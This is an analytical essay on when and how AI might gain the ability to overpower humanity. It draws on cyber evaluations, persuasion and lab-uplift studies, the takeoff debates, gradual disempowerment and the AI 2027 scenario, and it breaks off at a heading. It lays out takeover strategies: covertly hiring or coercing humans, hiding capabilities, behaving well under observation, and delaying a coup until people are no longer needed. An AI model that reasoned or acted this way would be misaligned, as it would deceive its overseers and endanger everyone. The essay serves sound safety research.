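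AI has since become much better at attacking networks. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes tests it ran on an Anthropic model in 2026. The hardest test the model completed was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. Mythos Preview didn't complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the office part of that network, so the result provides little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. A later version finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed the second simulation, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos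 becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

These networks were easy targets because nobody was defending them and the model paid no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI also told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. AISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it is inside, but cannot tell how it would do against well-defended ones. For a takeover, the lack of a penalty for setting off alarms may matter most. An attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, but only a 30% chance overall if the first failure alerts defenders who then stop the attack.

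A better objection to Karnofsky's view that a takeover requires research is that people who stage coups rarely invent anything. They use the positions they already hold in the army or the government. AI systems could do the same if countries put them in charge of weapons. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described to 80,000 Hours a scenario in which rival countries build large robot armies to keep up with each other, and the AIs that run them then turn on their owners. He thinks this would not require very superhuman ability. It might not require much research either. But it would require robots, and people would have to have handed over command of them, so it puts (d) later in the sequence.

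### Defenders with AI of their own

A takeover may also require much more than a general agent that can do research. Even a million agents that were excellent researchers would be far from able to defeat an army if they had no factories or weapons. At first, people would own the data centres, chip factories and power stations, and command the armed forces. They could also use AI to watch for AI attacks.

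Greenblatt thinks that when AI first automates a whole AI company, its chance of taking over at that moment is probably not very high, "because what are they going to do?" He expects takeover to become plausible soon afterwards, and perhaps surprisingly easy. But he also said that people disagree a lot about how much intellectual work helps with a takeover and what the physical bottlenecks are. His guess fits Kokotajlo's order, though it suggests the gap between (a) and (d) could be longer than Kokotajlo's "same month".

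Defenders can rely on their own AI only if it sides with them. Karnofsky rejects the idea that spreading AI across many companies and governments would create a safe balance of power. If the AIs have goals that differ from people's and are willing to coordinate, they would all be on the same side, and the outcome would depend on their total strength relative to that of humans. In the later interview, he named coordination, particularly between AIs at different companies, as one of the main obstacles to a takeover. He thinks people would be in serious trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons. If most of them were loyal, an attacker would face defenders that were just as capable and had far more equipment.

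The same AI could therefore be able to overpower humanity in one world but not in another. Unlike the ability to do remote work, the ability to overpower people (d) can also be lost, if security improves faster than AI does. Greenblatt hopes that protective measures will improve faster than capabilities, so that the chance of a successful takeover falls over time. Karnofsky likewise thinks it might be possible to make takeover extremely hard while AI is still at around human level, and to use that period to prepare for stronger systems.

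A failed attempt would also be very bad for the AI, because it would reveal the threat to people, who could respond by studying the system, restricting its successors or shutting it down. Greenblatt counts catching AIs in an early attempt among his reasons for hope. An AI with a 60% chance of success might meet some definitions of being able to overpower humanity and still have good reason not to try.

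### People in place of robots

An AI might not need robots to take over, because people already do physical work for strangers. Engineers build to a specification, couriers deliver sealed boxes, and laboratories run tests for clients they have never met. An AI with money could hire them under a false name, and few would ask what the work was for. In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs acquire buildings and servers through human allies, won over by deception, threats or honest promises of good treatment later. Greenblatt also thinks that an industrial base for a takeover could depend on human loyalists instead of robots.

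Karnofsky was sceptical in 2025 that AI could talk strangers into doing whatever it wanted. He said that adding a million scientists to a field would speed up its progress, but adding a million experts in persuasion would achieve very little. Political campaigns spend heavily on changing votes and seldom find anything with a large effect. He worried more about AI companions, which would have long relationships with the people they asked for help.

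Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against people who persuade professionally or in competitions, in four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale of 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated it again. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had collectively chosen the topics and had prepared for about eight hours each. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

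The AI won largely by writing more. It replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people's views changed, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. An AI recruiting by text would keep this advantage because it would have no reason to slow down, but it might lose it face to face or on the telephone.

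The fourth experiment measured behaviour, which partly answers Karnofsky's complaint that persuasion studies ask about views people hardly care about. Participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to a professional fundraiser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. But giving away a few pence is very different from renting a warehouse for a stranger or lying to the police. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new donation decision.

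However, an AI seeking human helpers would not need to persuade the average person. If one person in 100,000 were willing to help, an AI that contacted ten million people would find a hundred helpers, but it would also contact many people who might report it. Greenblatt thinks AIs could run large conspiracies more easily than humans can because they would not have to recruit people they could not trust, but an AI would face that problem again with every human it recruited.

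Some helpers would also need tacit knowledge, which people pick up by watching and practising and often cannot put into words. Much laboratory and factory work depends on it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could make up for missing experience. In the study, 153 people with little or no laboratory training had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through five tasks modelled on the steps of producing a virus. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

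AI made no significant difference to the main result, which was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.6 times. People with AI did tend to get further, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, those with AI were significantly better at keeping cells alive, with 80% succeeding compared with 63% of those without. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, possibly because a video can show a technique that text can only describe.

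The trial was too small to settle much. So few people finished the core sequence that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. It also used models from mid-2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. Tacit knowledge was sometimes less of a barrier than the researchers had expected, since far more novices than they had predicted managed to grow cells without AI. Hong and colleagues also tested people who had to work out for themselves what to ask, whereas an AI with money could hire trained technicians and give each one a familiar job. The result is evidence against the idea that AI could turn anyone into a capable assistant within weeks, at least with the models of 2025, but it is much weaker evidence about what AI could do if it chose its staff.

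Human labour would still be slow, and faster thinking would not speed up cell division or ocean shipping. An AI could plan well enough to waste no time between steps, but it would still have to wait for each step to finish, and the longer it waited, the more chances people would have to notice what it was doing.

Once people did notice, they could refuse to work, cut off the electricity or go to the authorities. Karnofsky thinks an attack that alarmed everyone but failed would be among the worst moves an AI could make, because people would trust AI less, watch it more closely and perhaps shut it down. Hired or deceived workers are therefore most useful before a conflict becomes open. After that, the AIs would need machines, or helpers who were loyal or too frightened to refuse. Even if the AIs won with human help, they would still depend on people to keep the power on, which is one reason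 a capable AI might wait.

### Putting the skills together

The experiments on hacking, persuasion and laboratory work each test one skill that an AI could use in a takeover. People set the goal in each experiment, and no one tried to stop the AI. A real attempt would have to combine such skills over months or years, in secret, against people and other AIs trying to prevent it. None of the experiments measures that combined ability, which could be much weaker or much stronger than the separate results suggest.

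Suppose a plan has five essential steps, and an AI has a 60% chance of succeeding at each. If the steps are independent, the whole plan succeeds about 8% of the time. If the AI instead has three independent ways of doing each step, each with a 60% chance of working, its chance per step rises to 94% and the plan succeeds about 72% of the time. The AI has more options but is no more skilled at any of them. In practice, failures would often be connected. For example, a botched break-in could also lead investigators to workers the AI had hired.

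A strong result on a single skill does not show that AI can overpower humanity, nor does a weak one show that it is far from being able to. For example, an AI that could not guide novices through laboratory work might choose a plan that did not involve lab work. A general research agent would have more options than a specialist and could look for new ones when a plan failed. This is perhaps the best reason to think that overpowering humanity requires generality.

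### The latest date

At the other end of the range, Cotra claims in Planned Obsolescence that a takeover would be trivial once AI reached supremacy in AI production. It is hard to see how people could win a war in which their help made every army and factory less effective.

However, this shows only when AI would certainly be strong enough. AI at that stage could do nearly all the physical work in the world's most complicated industry, so (b) would probably have passed already or be very close. Cotra's claim is therefore compatible with Kokotajlo's order, but also with AI mastering physical work first and becoming able to overpower people only afterwards.

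AI could be able to take over long before doing so was easy. Armies have won wars without being better than the enemy at farming or mining, and an AI would not need to outdo people at every stage of chip production to defeat them. It would need an advantage in the conflict itself, for as long as the conflict lasted. If clever planning and hired people can provide that advantage, (d) comes soon after (a), while robots still can't do plumbing or pick fruit. If the advantage requires factories and armed forces that AI systems control directly, somebody has to build those first, and (d) comes after (b) and closer to (c).

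## Whether control is lost before the economy changes or because it changes

Kokotajlo's four milestones do not include the point of no return. He had written about it three years before the LessWrong dialogue, and thought it would probably come before AI noticeably sped up world economic growth. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, expected AI to visibly transform the economy first. Christiano also helped describe a third possibility, that people might lose control because AI transforms the economy, without any AI having to defeat them.

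### The point of no return

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, objected to using world output (the combined gross domestic product, or GDP, of all countries) to date the arrival of powerful AI and measure the speed of takeoff. Some people had told him, for example, that such AI must be at least five years away, because otherwise it would already be adding to growth. He thought forecasters should care instead about when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. This could happen as late as the day an AI with bad goals builds swarms of microscopic robots, but he thought it would probably happen earlier, perhaps when a developer deployed the AI or finished training it, or even years before, if weaker systems had already set events on a bad course. He also expected people to lose influence over an extended period.

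Kokotajlo starts from the fact that better AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return. Each requires certain AI abilities and would follow them after some delay. The two sets of abilities have no obvious connection, and neither do the two delays, so anyone who expects both events at the same time has to explain why. This shows only that the order is uncertain, and Kokotajlo agreed that the point of no return might come years after growth speeds up. To show that it would probably come first, he needed reasons why people could lose control sooner than AI could speed up the economy.

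One reason is that new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems, but AI can only speed up the whole economy by doing many jobs more cheaply than people do. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would replace almost no workers, yet it might be worth the money to a political faction that wanted the best strategist in the world. Another reason is that transforming the economy takes time, because companies have to design new products and robots, build factories and displace established competitors. Wars can be quicker, and Kokotajlo suspected that politics was quicker still.

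An AI might not need a war if it could neutralise the people trying to restrain it, because its position would then improve with time. Kokotajlo describes these people, as of 2020, as a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" who wrote blog posts. If a developer's safety method had failed, the AI would only have to persuade officials that the method had worked and that its critics were paranoid, as many respected people would probably already be saying.

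Kokotajlo listed several other paths to a point of no return before growth speeds up:

- **Fast takeoff.** AI goes from doing nothing important to doing everything well, too quickly for companies to make much use of the stages in between.
- **Careless owners.** A company or government that dismisses the risk uses its AI to win the argument about safety. The AI needs no goals of its own.
- **Hoarding.** Rival powers keep their best AI off the market, so it adds nothing to growth.
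- **Persuasion tools.** AI damages public reasoning so badly that people can no longer agree on how to handle AI.
- **Catastrophe.** Somebody uses new technology to cause a global disaster. Kokotajlo counted dozens of actors who could already do this, and none who could speed up world growth.
- **Overtaking.** By the time one generation of AI has raised growth, researchers have built several better ones, and at least one of them can take control quickly.

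He also allowed for paths he had not thought of. The more paths there are, the more likely it is that at least one comes before faster growth, although they don't all explain the same thing. Hoarding, for instance, explains why growth might stay low, but people would still have to lose control in some other way.

AI could cause a disaster in many ways, but it could be useful in many more, so perhaps growth would speed up first. Kokotajlo answered this objection in another version of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argued that growth would speed up only if AI automated an unusually large fraction of human tasks. If that fraction were, for illustration, 30%, AI that could do so much might well be able to cause a point of no return too. Growth would speed up first if a much smaller fraction were enough, or if the dangerous abilities were among the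 last to arrive.

### European conquest before industrial growth

Kokotajlo found a precedent in European colonialism, when many peoples passed their point of no return long before world economic growth accelerated. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, while world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Historians usually date the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1760, and growth didn't really pick up until around 1850.

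One commenter objected that growth was already extraordinary by 1700, especially in the leading countries. The commenter used population figures, which are a rough guide to output before industrialisation. The annual growth rates were:

| Period | United Kingdom | Spain | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

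Even 0.14% a year was fast for the time. At that rate, a population doubles in about 500 years, and the world's population would have grown about 4000-fold from 5000 BC to AD 1000. Rough estimates of the actual increase are closer to 50-fold.

Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, since growth will probably speed up in a few countries first. But he pointed out that world output had also grown quickly in some earlier centuries, such as the ninth, when it grew 0.23% a year. Until about 1700, an observer could have attributed the faster growth to recovery from disasters or to noise, and by then the point of no return had passed.

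In the commenter's modern version of the episode, US output would double in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then again in seven. Events would become clearly strange during the seven-year doubling, and an observer would first suspect a new era of growth at the end of it. Kokotajlo found this plausible, but he still took seriously a wider gap between the loss of control and faster growth. He conceded that the history supported such a gap less than he had thought.

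The figures support his argument better for Spain than for Britain. Spain's population had been growing only slightly faster than the world's when Spanish forces conquered Mexico and Peru in the early sixteenth century, and its growth hardly sped up afterwards. Britain's growth was exceptional well before it ruled India. In both cases, though, the conquerors came from overseas. The Aztecs had no way to learn Spain's growth rate, whereas governments today can examine the accounts of AI companies. Smallpox and local allies also contributed greatly to the Spanish victory in Mexico, so it is hard to say how small a technological advantage is enough.

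Matthew Barnett, another commenter, offered different historical evidence for Kokotajlo's view. Steam engines, electric motors and computers all required costly reorganisation before they raised output, and economists who study such technologies have found that they can even reduce it at first. This is a good reason to expect a delay before AI raises growth, but it doesn't show that people would lose control during the delay.

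### Four years, then one

Christiano's rival forecast in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) included a testable prediction that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

 He called this a slow takeoff, although it would be very fast by ordinary standards. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, since 1.19 multiplied by itself four times is about 2:

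| Annual growth | Time to double |
|---|---|
| 3% (roughly today's rate) | 23 years |
| 9% | 8 years |
| 19% | 4 years |
| 41% | 2 years |
| 100% | 1 year |

Kokotajlo counted growth as noticeably faster once it reached about 9%, so growth could meet his standard and still be far below the rate needed to double world output in four years. The research group AI Impacts notes that Bostrom used "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries and "fast" for those lasting minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's standard.

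A comment under the post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a simple case in which people produce a fixed amount and AI adds output of the same kind that triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI's output grows from equalling people's output to three times as much. Over the four years before that, AI's output grows from almost nothing to equal people's, which roughly doubles the economy. With a little ordinary growth added, Christiano's prediction comes true.

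If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced an eighth as much as people. By then AI would have added little more than an eighth to the economy, so the prediction would fail. The result therefore depends heavily on how quickly AI spreads once it becomes useful.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the best version. Before anyone has incredibly powerful AI, someone should have very powerful AI that affects economic growth and military strength almost as much. Investors would have a strong reason to fund it. If a developer could raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier, half that sum should have been enough to train one that could transform the economy and make enormous profits in the meantime. An AI strong enough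 to take over would then appear in a world that was already changing dramatically, where other people had AI nearly as good.

Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Kokotajlo put the chance at about 85% when he defined a fast takeoff by the doubling test.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), went through Christiano's essay almost line by line in September 2021 and then debated him. MIRI (2021) published the transcript that November. In Yudkowsky's main forecast, the economy grows at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds, so AI never doubles world output over four years.

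Yudkowsky accepted that slightly weaker AIs would come before powerful AI, but thought they would have much less effect. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average and grows if each produces 1.001, even though the two reactors could have almost identical designs. Chimpanzees have brains similar to human ones, but have made no progress towards reaching the Moon. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing might do nothing suspicious because its operators could notice the rest, while one that could hide everything might act.

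Christiano answered the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so if general intelligence is a great help, he expected them to look for it early and accept a slow or expensive version. Yudkowsky replied that this might explain the path evolution took, but did not show that AI progress would be smoother. He added that in evolution, at least, a modest change in design had brought a huge range of new abilities. Christiano's point makes sudden jumps less likely but does not rule them out, because developers can only pursue improvements they know how to find.

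They also disagreed about deployment. Yudkowsky thought that law and bureaucracy limited growth more than technology did. AI might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but regulators would take as long as before to approve it. AI that could build houses cheaply would still need permission to build them. He expected such barriers to hold until an AI was powerful enough to ignore them. Christiano expected an intermediate stage, in which AI could be deployed much faster than the AI of the day, though not as fast as the most powerful systems. He later told Kokotajlo that AI products would have far shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could use one generation of AI to speed up growth before a much better one existed. Kokotajlo found this helpful but still expected the point of no return to come first.

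Much of the dispute is therefore about whether one generation of AI will spread through the economy before researchers invent the next. If useful AI takes four years to spread and researchers need only two more to build AI that can take over, the economy has no time to double. For the same reason, forecasts that powerful AI will arrive soon are hard to combine with Christiano's prediction. For the first one-year doubling to begin in 2030, a four-year doubling would have had to begin by 2026, with growth averaging 19% a year instead of 3%. His prediction looks less likely the longer growth stays ordinary while AI advances quickly, unless the AI that could transform the economy is further away than many people think.

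People could still have warning even if a prediction about output failed. Kokotajlo agreed that the stock-market value of leading AI companies would be a much better indicator than world output. In one of his scenarios, profitable weaker systems and a series of smaller failures alarm everyone before the point of no return, but the new technology has not yet spread far enough to raise growth.

Yudkowsky doubted that alarm would help much. He complained that during the Covid pandemic, governments had not rushed to build more vaccine factories even after rich countries had secured most of their own doses. He also thought that even if Christiano was right that cruder AI would double the economy first, people could still lose control of a later AI, and it could kill everyone.

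### Losing control through automation

In the scenarios of Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky, people usually lose control to AI before it has changed the economy much. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI seizing power. People influence companies and governments by voting, buying and owning things, but also because their work is needed. A government that depends on its citizens' work has reasons to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content, whatever its leaders would prefer. Those reasons weaken if AI does the work instead.

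The process might go like this:

1. AI does more and more jobs better or more cheaply than people, and companies that keep employing people lose business to companies that don't.
2. People earn a shrinking share of all income, so their spending has less effect on what the economy produces.
3. Governments collect most of their taxes from businesses that AI runs. Like some governments that live on oil, they can afford to neglect their citizens.
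4. AI takes over the work of soldiers, police and officials. Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse.
5. The businesses and agencies that benefit use AI to influence laws and public opinion in their favour, which makes the earlier steps harder to reverse.
6. Food, electricity and defence come to depend on AI so completely that people cannot switch it off or replace it without disaster.

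This could happen without people becoming poorer. If output doubled every four years and people's total income stayed the same, their share of output would fall by seven-eighths in 12 years. They could live as well as before while having much less say over what the economy did. It could also happen without growth speeding up. Companies might replace people with AI that was only slightly cheaper, which would change who did the work much more than how much the economy produced.

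Christiano described a related process in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. AI becomes very good at improving whatever people can measure, which is not quite what they want. It might reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing crime, or increase people's wealth on paper while they lose effective control of resources. Because the measurements look good, people hand over more decisions, until they can no longer understand the systems well enough to correct them.

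The same essay has a more violent second part, in which some AI systems have learned to seek influence and behave well as long as that helps them gain it. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack disrupts society, and many of these systems stop cooperating at about the same time. People cannot recover because they depend on the systems for too much. In this scenario, AI takes over only after wide automation has given it the opportunity. The visible transformation that Christiano had predicted in 2018 would give people plenty of warning about AI systems while also making them dependent on those systems.

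### Owners and voters with obedient AI

These steps need not remove anyone's legal authority. Shareholders would still own companies, and voters would still choose governments. If AI followed its owners' instructions, they could tell it to stop, and voters could elect a government that taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income. Pensioners already live without working, and their votes count as much as anyone else's. Norway has earned a great deal from oil for decades without its government neglecting its citizens.

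Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system follow its developer's intentions would not be enough. One problem is that obedient AI has to obey particular people, and most people own few shares in AI companies and command no troops. Today, a president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers and officials to go along with it, but obedient robots would not refuse. Humans would technically still be in control, since the president could correct or stop the machines, but nearly everyone else would have lost their influence.

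Competition also pushes companies and countries to hand decisions to AI. A company whose directors insist on understanding every decision will be slower than its rivals, and a country that keeps AI out of its armed forces may fear losing a war. Companies and countries could order their AI to stop, but only by accepting a serious loss. They might all prefer that everyone go more slowly and still be unable to agree on it. As for Norway, it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. It shows that a rich source of income need not ruin a democracy, but it doesn't show what a state would do if it no longer needed its people.

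But obedient AI would also help people resist. Honest AI advisers could warn voters about what was happening and help rival governments negotiate limits and verify compliance. Early on, people would still be needed and could use that leverage to secure a share in AI companies, a guaranteed income and strict rules for military AI. The objection is therefore a good argument against the idea that automation inevitably ends human control. It is less convincing as a prediction that people will keep control, because voters and owners would have to act before they had lost much, when the danger was easiest to ignore.

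Gradual disempowerment also takes time, partly because firms are slow to adopt new technology. If AI becomes able to overpower humanity in the same year that it can do nearly all remote work, as Kokotajlo expected, it could take over while governments still depend on human taxpayers and soldiers. Gradual disempowerment matters most if AI progress is slow, or if AI stays obedient long after it becomes strong enough to take over.

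### What would favour each account

Ordinary economic growth in the short run is only weak evidence about which comes first. Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky would expect it until shortly before people lost control, or even later, but someone who thinks powerful AI is decades away would also expect ordinary growth. If world output doubled over four years while people could still easily correct and replace their AI systems, that would be strong evidence against the view that control is lost first.

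Control is more likely to be lost before the economy changes if AI companies have systems far better than anything they sell, or if governments keep the best ones for themselves. Tests showing that models hide their abilities, or behave well only when they detect that someone is watching, would also be evidence for this order. Officials relying on an AI's own assurances of safety would be especially worrying. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems without authorisation, but an incident that people contain is very different from an irreversible loss of control. Agents that kept running despite determined efforts to stop them would be much stronger evidence.

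Gradual disempowerment would show up in more public records. Wages would fall as a share of income even as output rose, governments would get less of their revenue from workers, and armies would replace troops with machines. Officials would approve decisions they had no practical way to check. Most of these changes could happen while people still had control, so the most direct evidence would come from attempts to reverse them. If a hospital system or a tax authority could run for a month without its AI, people would still have a choice about using it. They would have lost that choice if one government after another tried to withdraw AI from an essential service and had to give up.

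## Why AI able to take over might wait until it no longer needs people

People might come to depend on AI too heavily to switch it off, but for some time AI would depend on people too. Human workers supply the electricity, spare parts and new chips that data centres need. This dependence is why Kokotajlo's waiting coalition leaves people alive until it no longer needs them.

Years could pass between AI gaining the ability to defeat humanity and taking control, and again between taking control and killing people. An AI might delay taking control because the attempt could fail. Even after safely taking control, it might delay killing people because it would soon stop running without human workers, and it could need them for a long time.

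### What AI would need to survive alone

Cotra describes a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep growing without people, and counts the physical equipment as part of it. AI that only knew how to do the work would therefore not be self-sufficient. For example, AI might be able to run every power station with robots, but if people still did that job and then all died, the AI would have to build and install the robots before the grid failed.

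Merely staying switched on would take constant repairs, and growth would take much more. The AI would have to provide:

- electricity, which means running and repairing power stations and grids, and later building new ones
- chips, which means turning very pure quartz into silicon wafers, etching circuits into them and keeping the etching machines correctly adjusted
- factories and data centres, which means construction, wiring and moving parts from one machine to the next
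- raw materials, which means mining quartz and metal ores, often in remote places, and transporting them
- repairs to all of this, including the robots that do the repairing

Human labour is still part of every item on the list. At first, AI could grow without it by making its software more efficient and fitting more copies on the same chips, but Cotra expects those gains to run out. To keep growing after that, the AI would have to find new sources of energy and materials, cope with the heat and pollution from its own industry, and protect itself from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

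An AI might not have to be fully self-sufficient on the day people died. It would need enough robots, power and spare parts to build whatever it still lacked before its existing equipment wore out. Nobody knows how much that is. Since underestimating it would be fatal to the AI, a cautious AI would have reason to build far more than its best estimate of the minimum.

### Cotra and Lee on how long this would take

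In January 2026 Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. When Cotra and Lee debated the question in the magazine Asterisk, Lee put the chance of such a population existing within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10–20% chance that one would never exist.

The main disagreement is about physical work. By Cotra's account, Lee had written that he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary *cognitive* abilities within ten years. He doubts, however, that robots will be ready. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply the right force, whereas it is easier for a robot to dance than to pick something up without crushing it. Human bodies also last for decades and heal when cut. A robot that looks impressive in a demonstration is still useless to most businesses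 if its elbow motor wears out after a week.

Lee once overestimated how quickly robots would spread. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a lot since then, but they are still not everywhere. He could not name a technology they lacked, and suspected that repairs, human maintenance work and thin profit margins had held them back. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a humanoid prototype with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion cheap robots that are easy to repair.

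Cotra replied that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. She suspects that poor AI, rather than poor hardware, keeps them from being very useful, in which case better AI would make the existing designs much more useful. Even then, if factories made 10,000 robots this year and doubled production every year, they would need a little over 13 years to make 100 million in total. Cotra's ten-year forecast therefore requires faster growth, fewer robots or some other technology. She thinks AI might bypass robots by inventing microscopic, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find something, but thinks it could take decades.

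Lee's other doubt is about tacit knowledge. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop one particular machine from failing. Cotra replied that chip companies have a financial reason to train AI on that knowledge while the specialists are still at work, and that future AI may be good enough at learning to work out the rest by trial and error. Her first answer works only if AI learns from the specialists before they are gone, so an AI that already had the power to take over would have a reason to wait.

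If Lee is right, an AI that could overpower humanity in the 2030s might need human workers until the 2070s or later. Under Cotra's forecast, it might need them only briefly, or not at all if AI became self-sufficient before it could overpower humanity.

### How many people AI would still need

Full self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and Cotra expects weaker versions to matter more for policy. These versions differ in how many people an AI population needs and whether those people must be experts or could follow the AI's orders while wearing cameras and earpieces.

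Lee thinks a society in which AI directed willing human bodies in this way would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace those bodies. He hopes people would refuse to live like that. Cotra suggested that a few thousand people might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thought it would be more like tens of millions, because the work that robots can't do is spread over the whole planet. If the AI needs a resource from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there to do the 1% of the job that the robot can't.

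Cotra guesses that the current AI population depends on tens of millions of people. She would like researchers to map the whole production chain, count the people in it and track how the number falls. If AI needed only a few thousand or a few hundred people, it could rely on defectors or people it had coerced, and a strike by everyone else would not stop it.

Over the next two or three years, Cotra would track the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoid robots produced, and whether general-purpose robots get better at coping with small changes around them. If that technology stagnated, she would push back her forecast for the robot route. Lee would also look at cost and ease of repair. He would take rapid growth in the number of humanoid robots as a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs for them to use.

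Cotra and Lee would interpret the spread of specialised machines differently. Cotra would count any automation of the chain as progress. Lee expects companies to bolt specialised robots to factory floors and hire people to carry parts to them, so if these machines boomed without many humanoids, he would see that as a sign that people were still essential.

### The order of events in AI 2027

*AI 2027* shows what waiting might look like if robots arrived quickly. An American company called OpenBrain automates its research, and a Chinese rival follows a few months behind. The AI Futures Project gives these dates in the ending where the race continues:

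| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | AI can do the work of the best programmers in AI research |
| August 2027 | AI can do all cognitive AI research as well as the best people |
| September 2027 | OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against it |
| October 2027 | A committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 has designed a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests |
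| December 2027 | AI is far better than the best people at every cognitive task |
| 2028 | AI directs human workers in special economic zones, which by the end of the year make a million robots a month |
| 2029 | America and China agree to replace their AIs with a single shared one |
| Mid-2030 | The shared AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors |

In AI 2027, people lose control long before the last chapter, "Takeover". December 2027 is "probably the last month" in which they have any plausible chance of controlling their future. The AI system Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup that month, but it holds back because people could probably still "pull the plug". Instead, it makes itself useful to officials and gradually gains influence over them.

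In 2028 AI transforms the economy with a lot of human help. Displaced workers move to the zones for very high pay, and Agent-5 instructs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even people who knew nothing about construction could do this work if a superintelligence coached them through every step.

If production of humanoid robots started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, it would take about ten years to reach a million a month, or 12 million a year. The scenario's zones get there in about one year, though the comparison is loose because many of their robots would not be humanoid. Kokotajlo based the pace on the conversion of American car factories to aircraft production in the Second World War, and guessed that superintelligent managers could carry out such a conversion about five times faster. If he is wrong, the scenario's later events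 would be delayed, but not the loss of control in December 2027, which happens before the robots exist.

In August 2026, on the *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* episode of his AI risk podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Lifland why a superintelligent AI would take more than two years to act. Lifland answered that it would lose very little by waiting. The main danger would be people taking back control, which the AI would know was extremely unlikely. In the meantime, it would want to be very sure it had a self-sufficient industrial base. Lifland admitted that he and his co-authors had not thought much about the exact timing.

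Lifland found this combination slightly odd, since the AI is certain of its hold on people but uncertain of its own industry. Still, an AI could have every government's trust and not know whether its robots could run a chip factory unaided. But by late 2029 the zones are overcrowded with robots and factories, only a few niche industries still sell anything to the robot economy, and everyone knows that the AI could overpower them. Doubt about its industry alone hardly explains the last few months of waiting, and the authors add that this AI cares so much about reliable success that it waits "unusually long". It kills people when they get in the way of its expansion. A shorter summary from the AI Futures Project has a simpler order, in which the AI releases the weapon once there are enough robots.

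### Acting now or later

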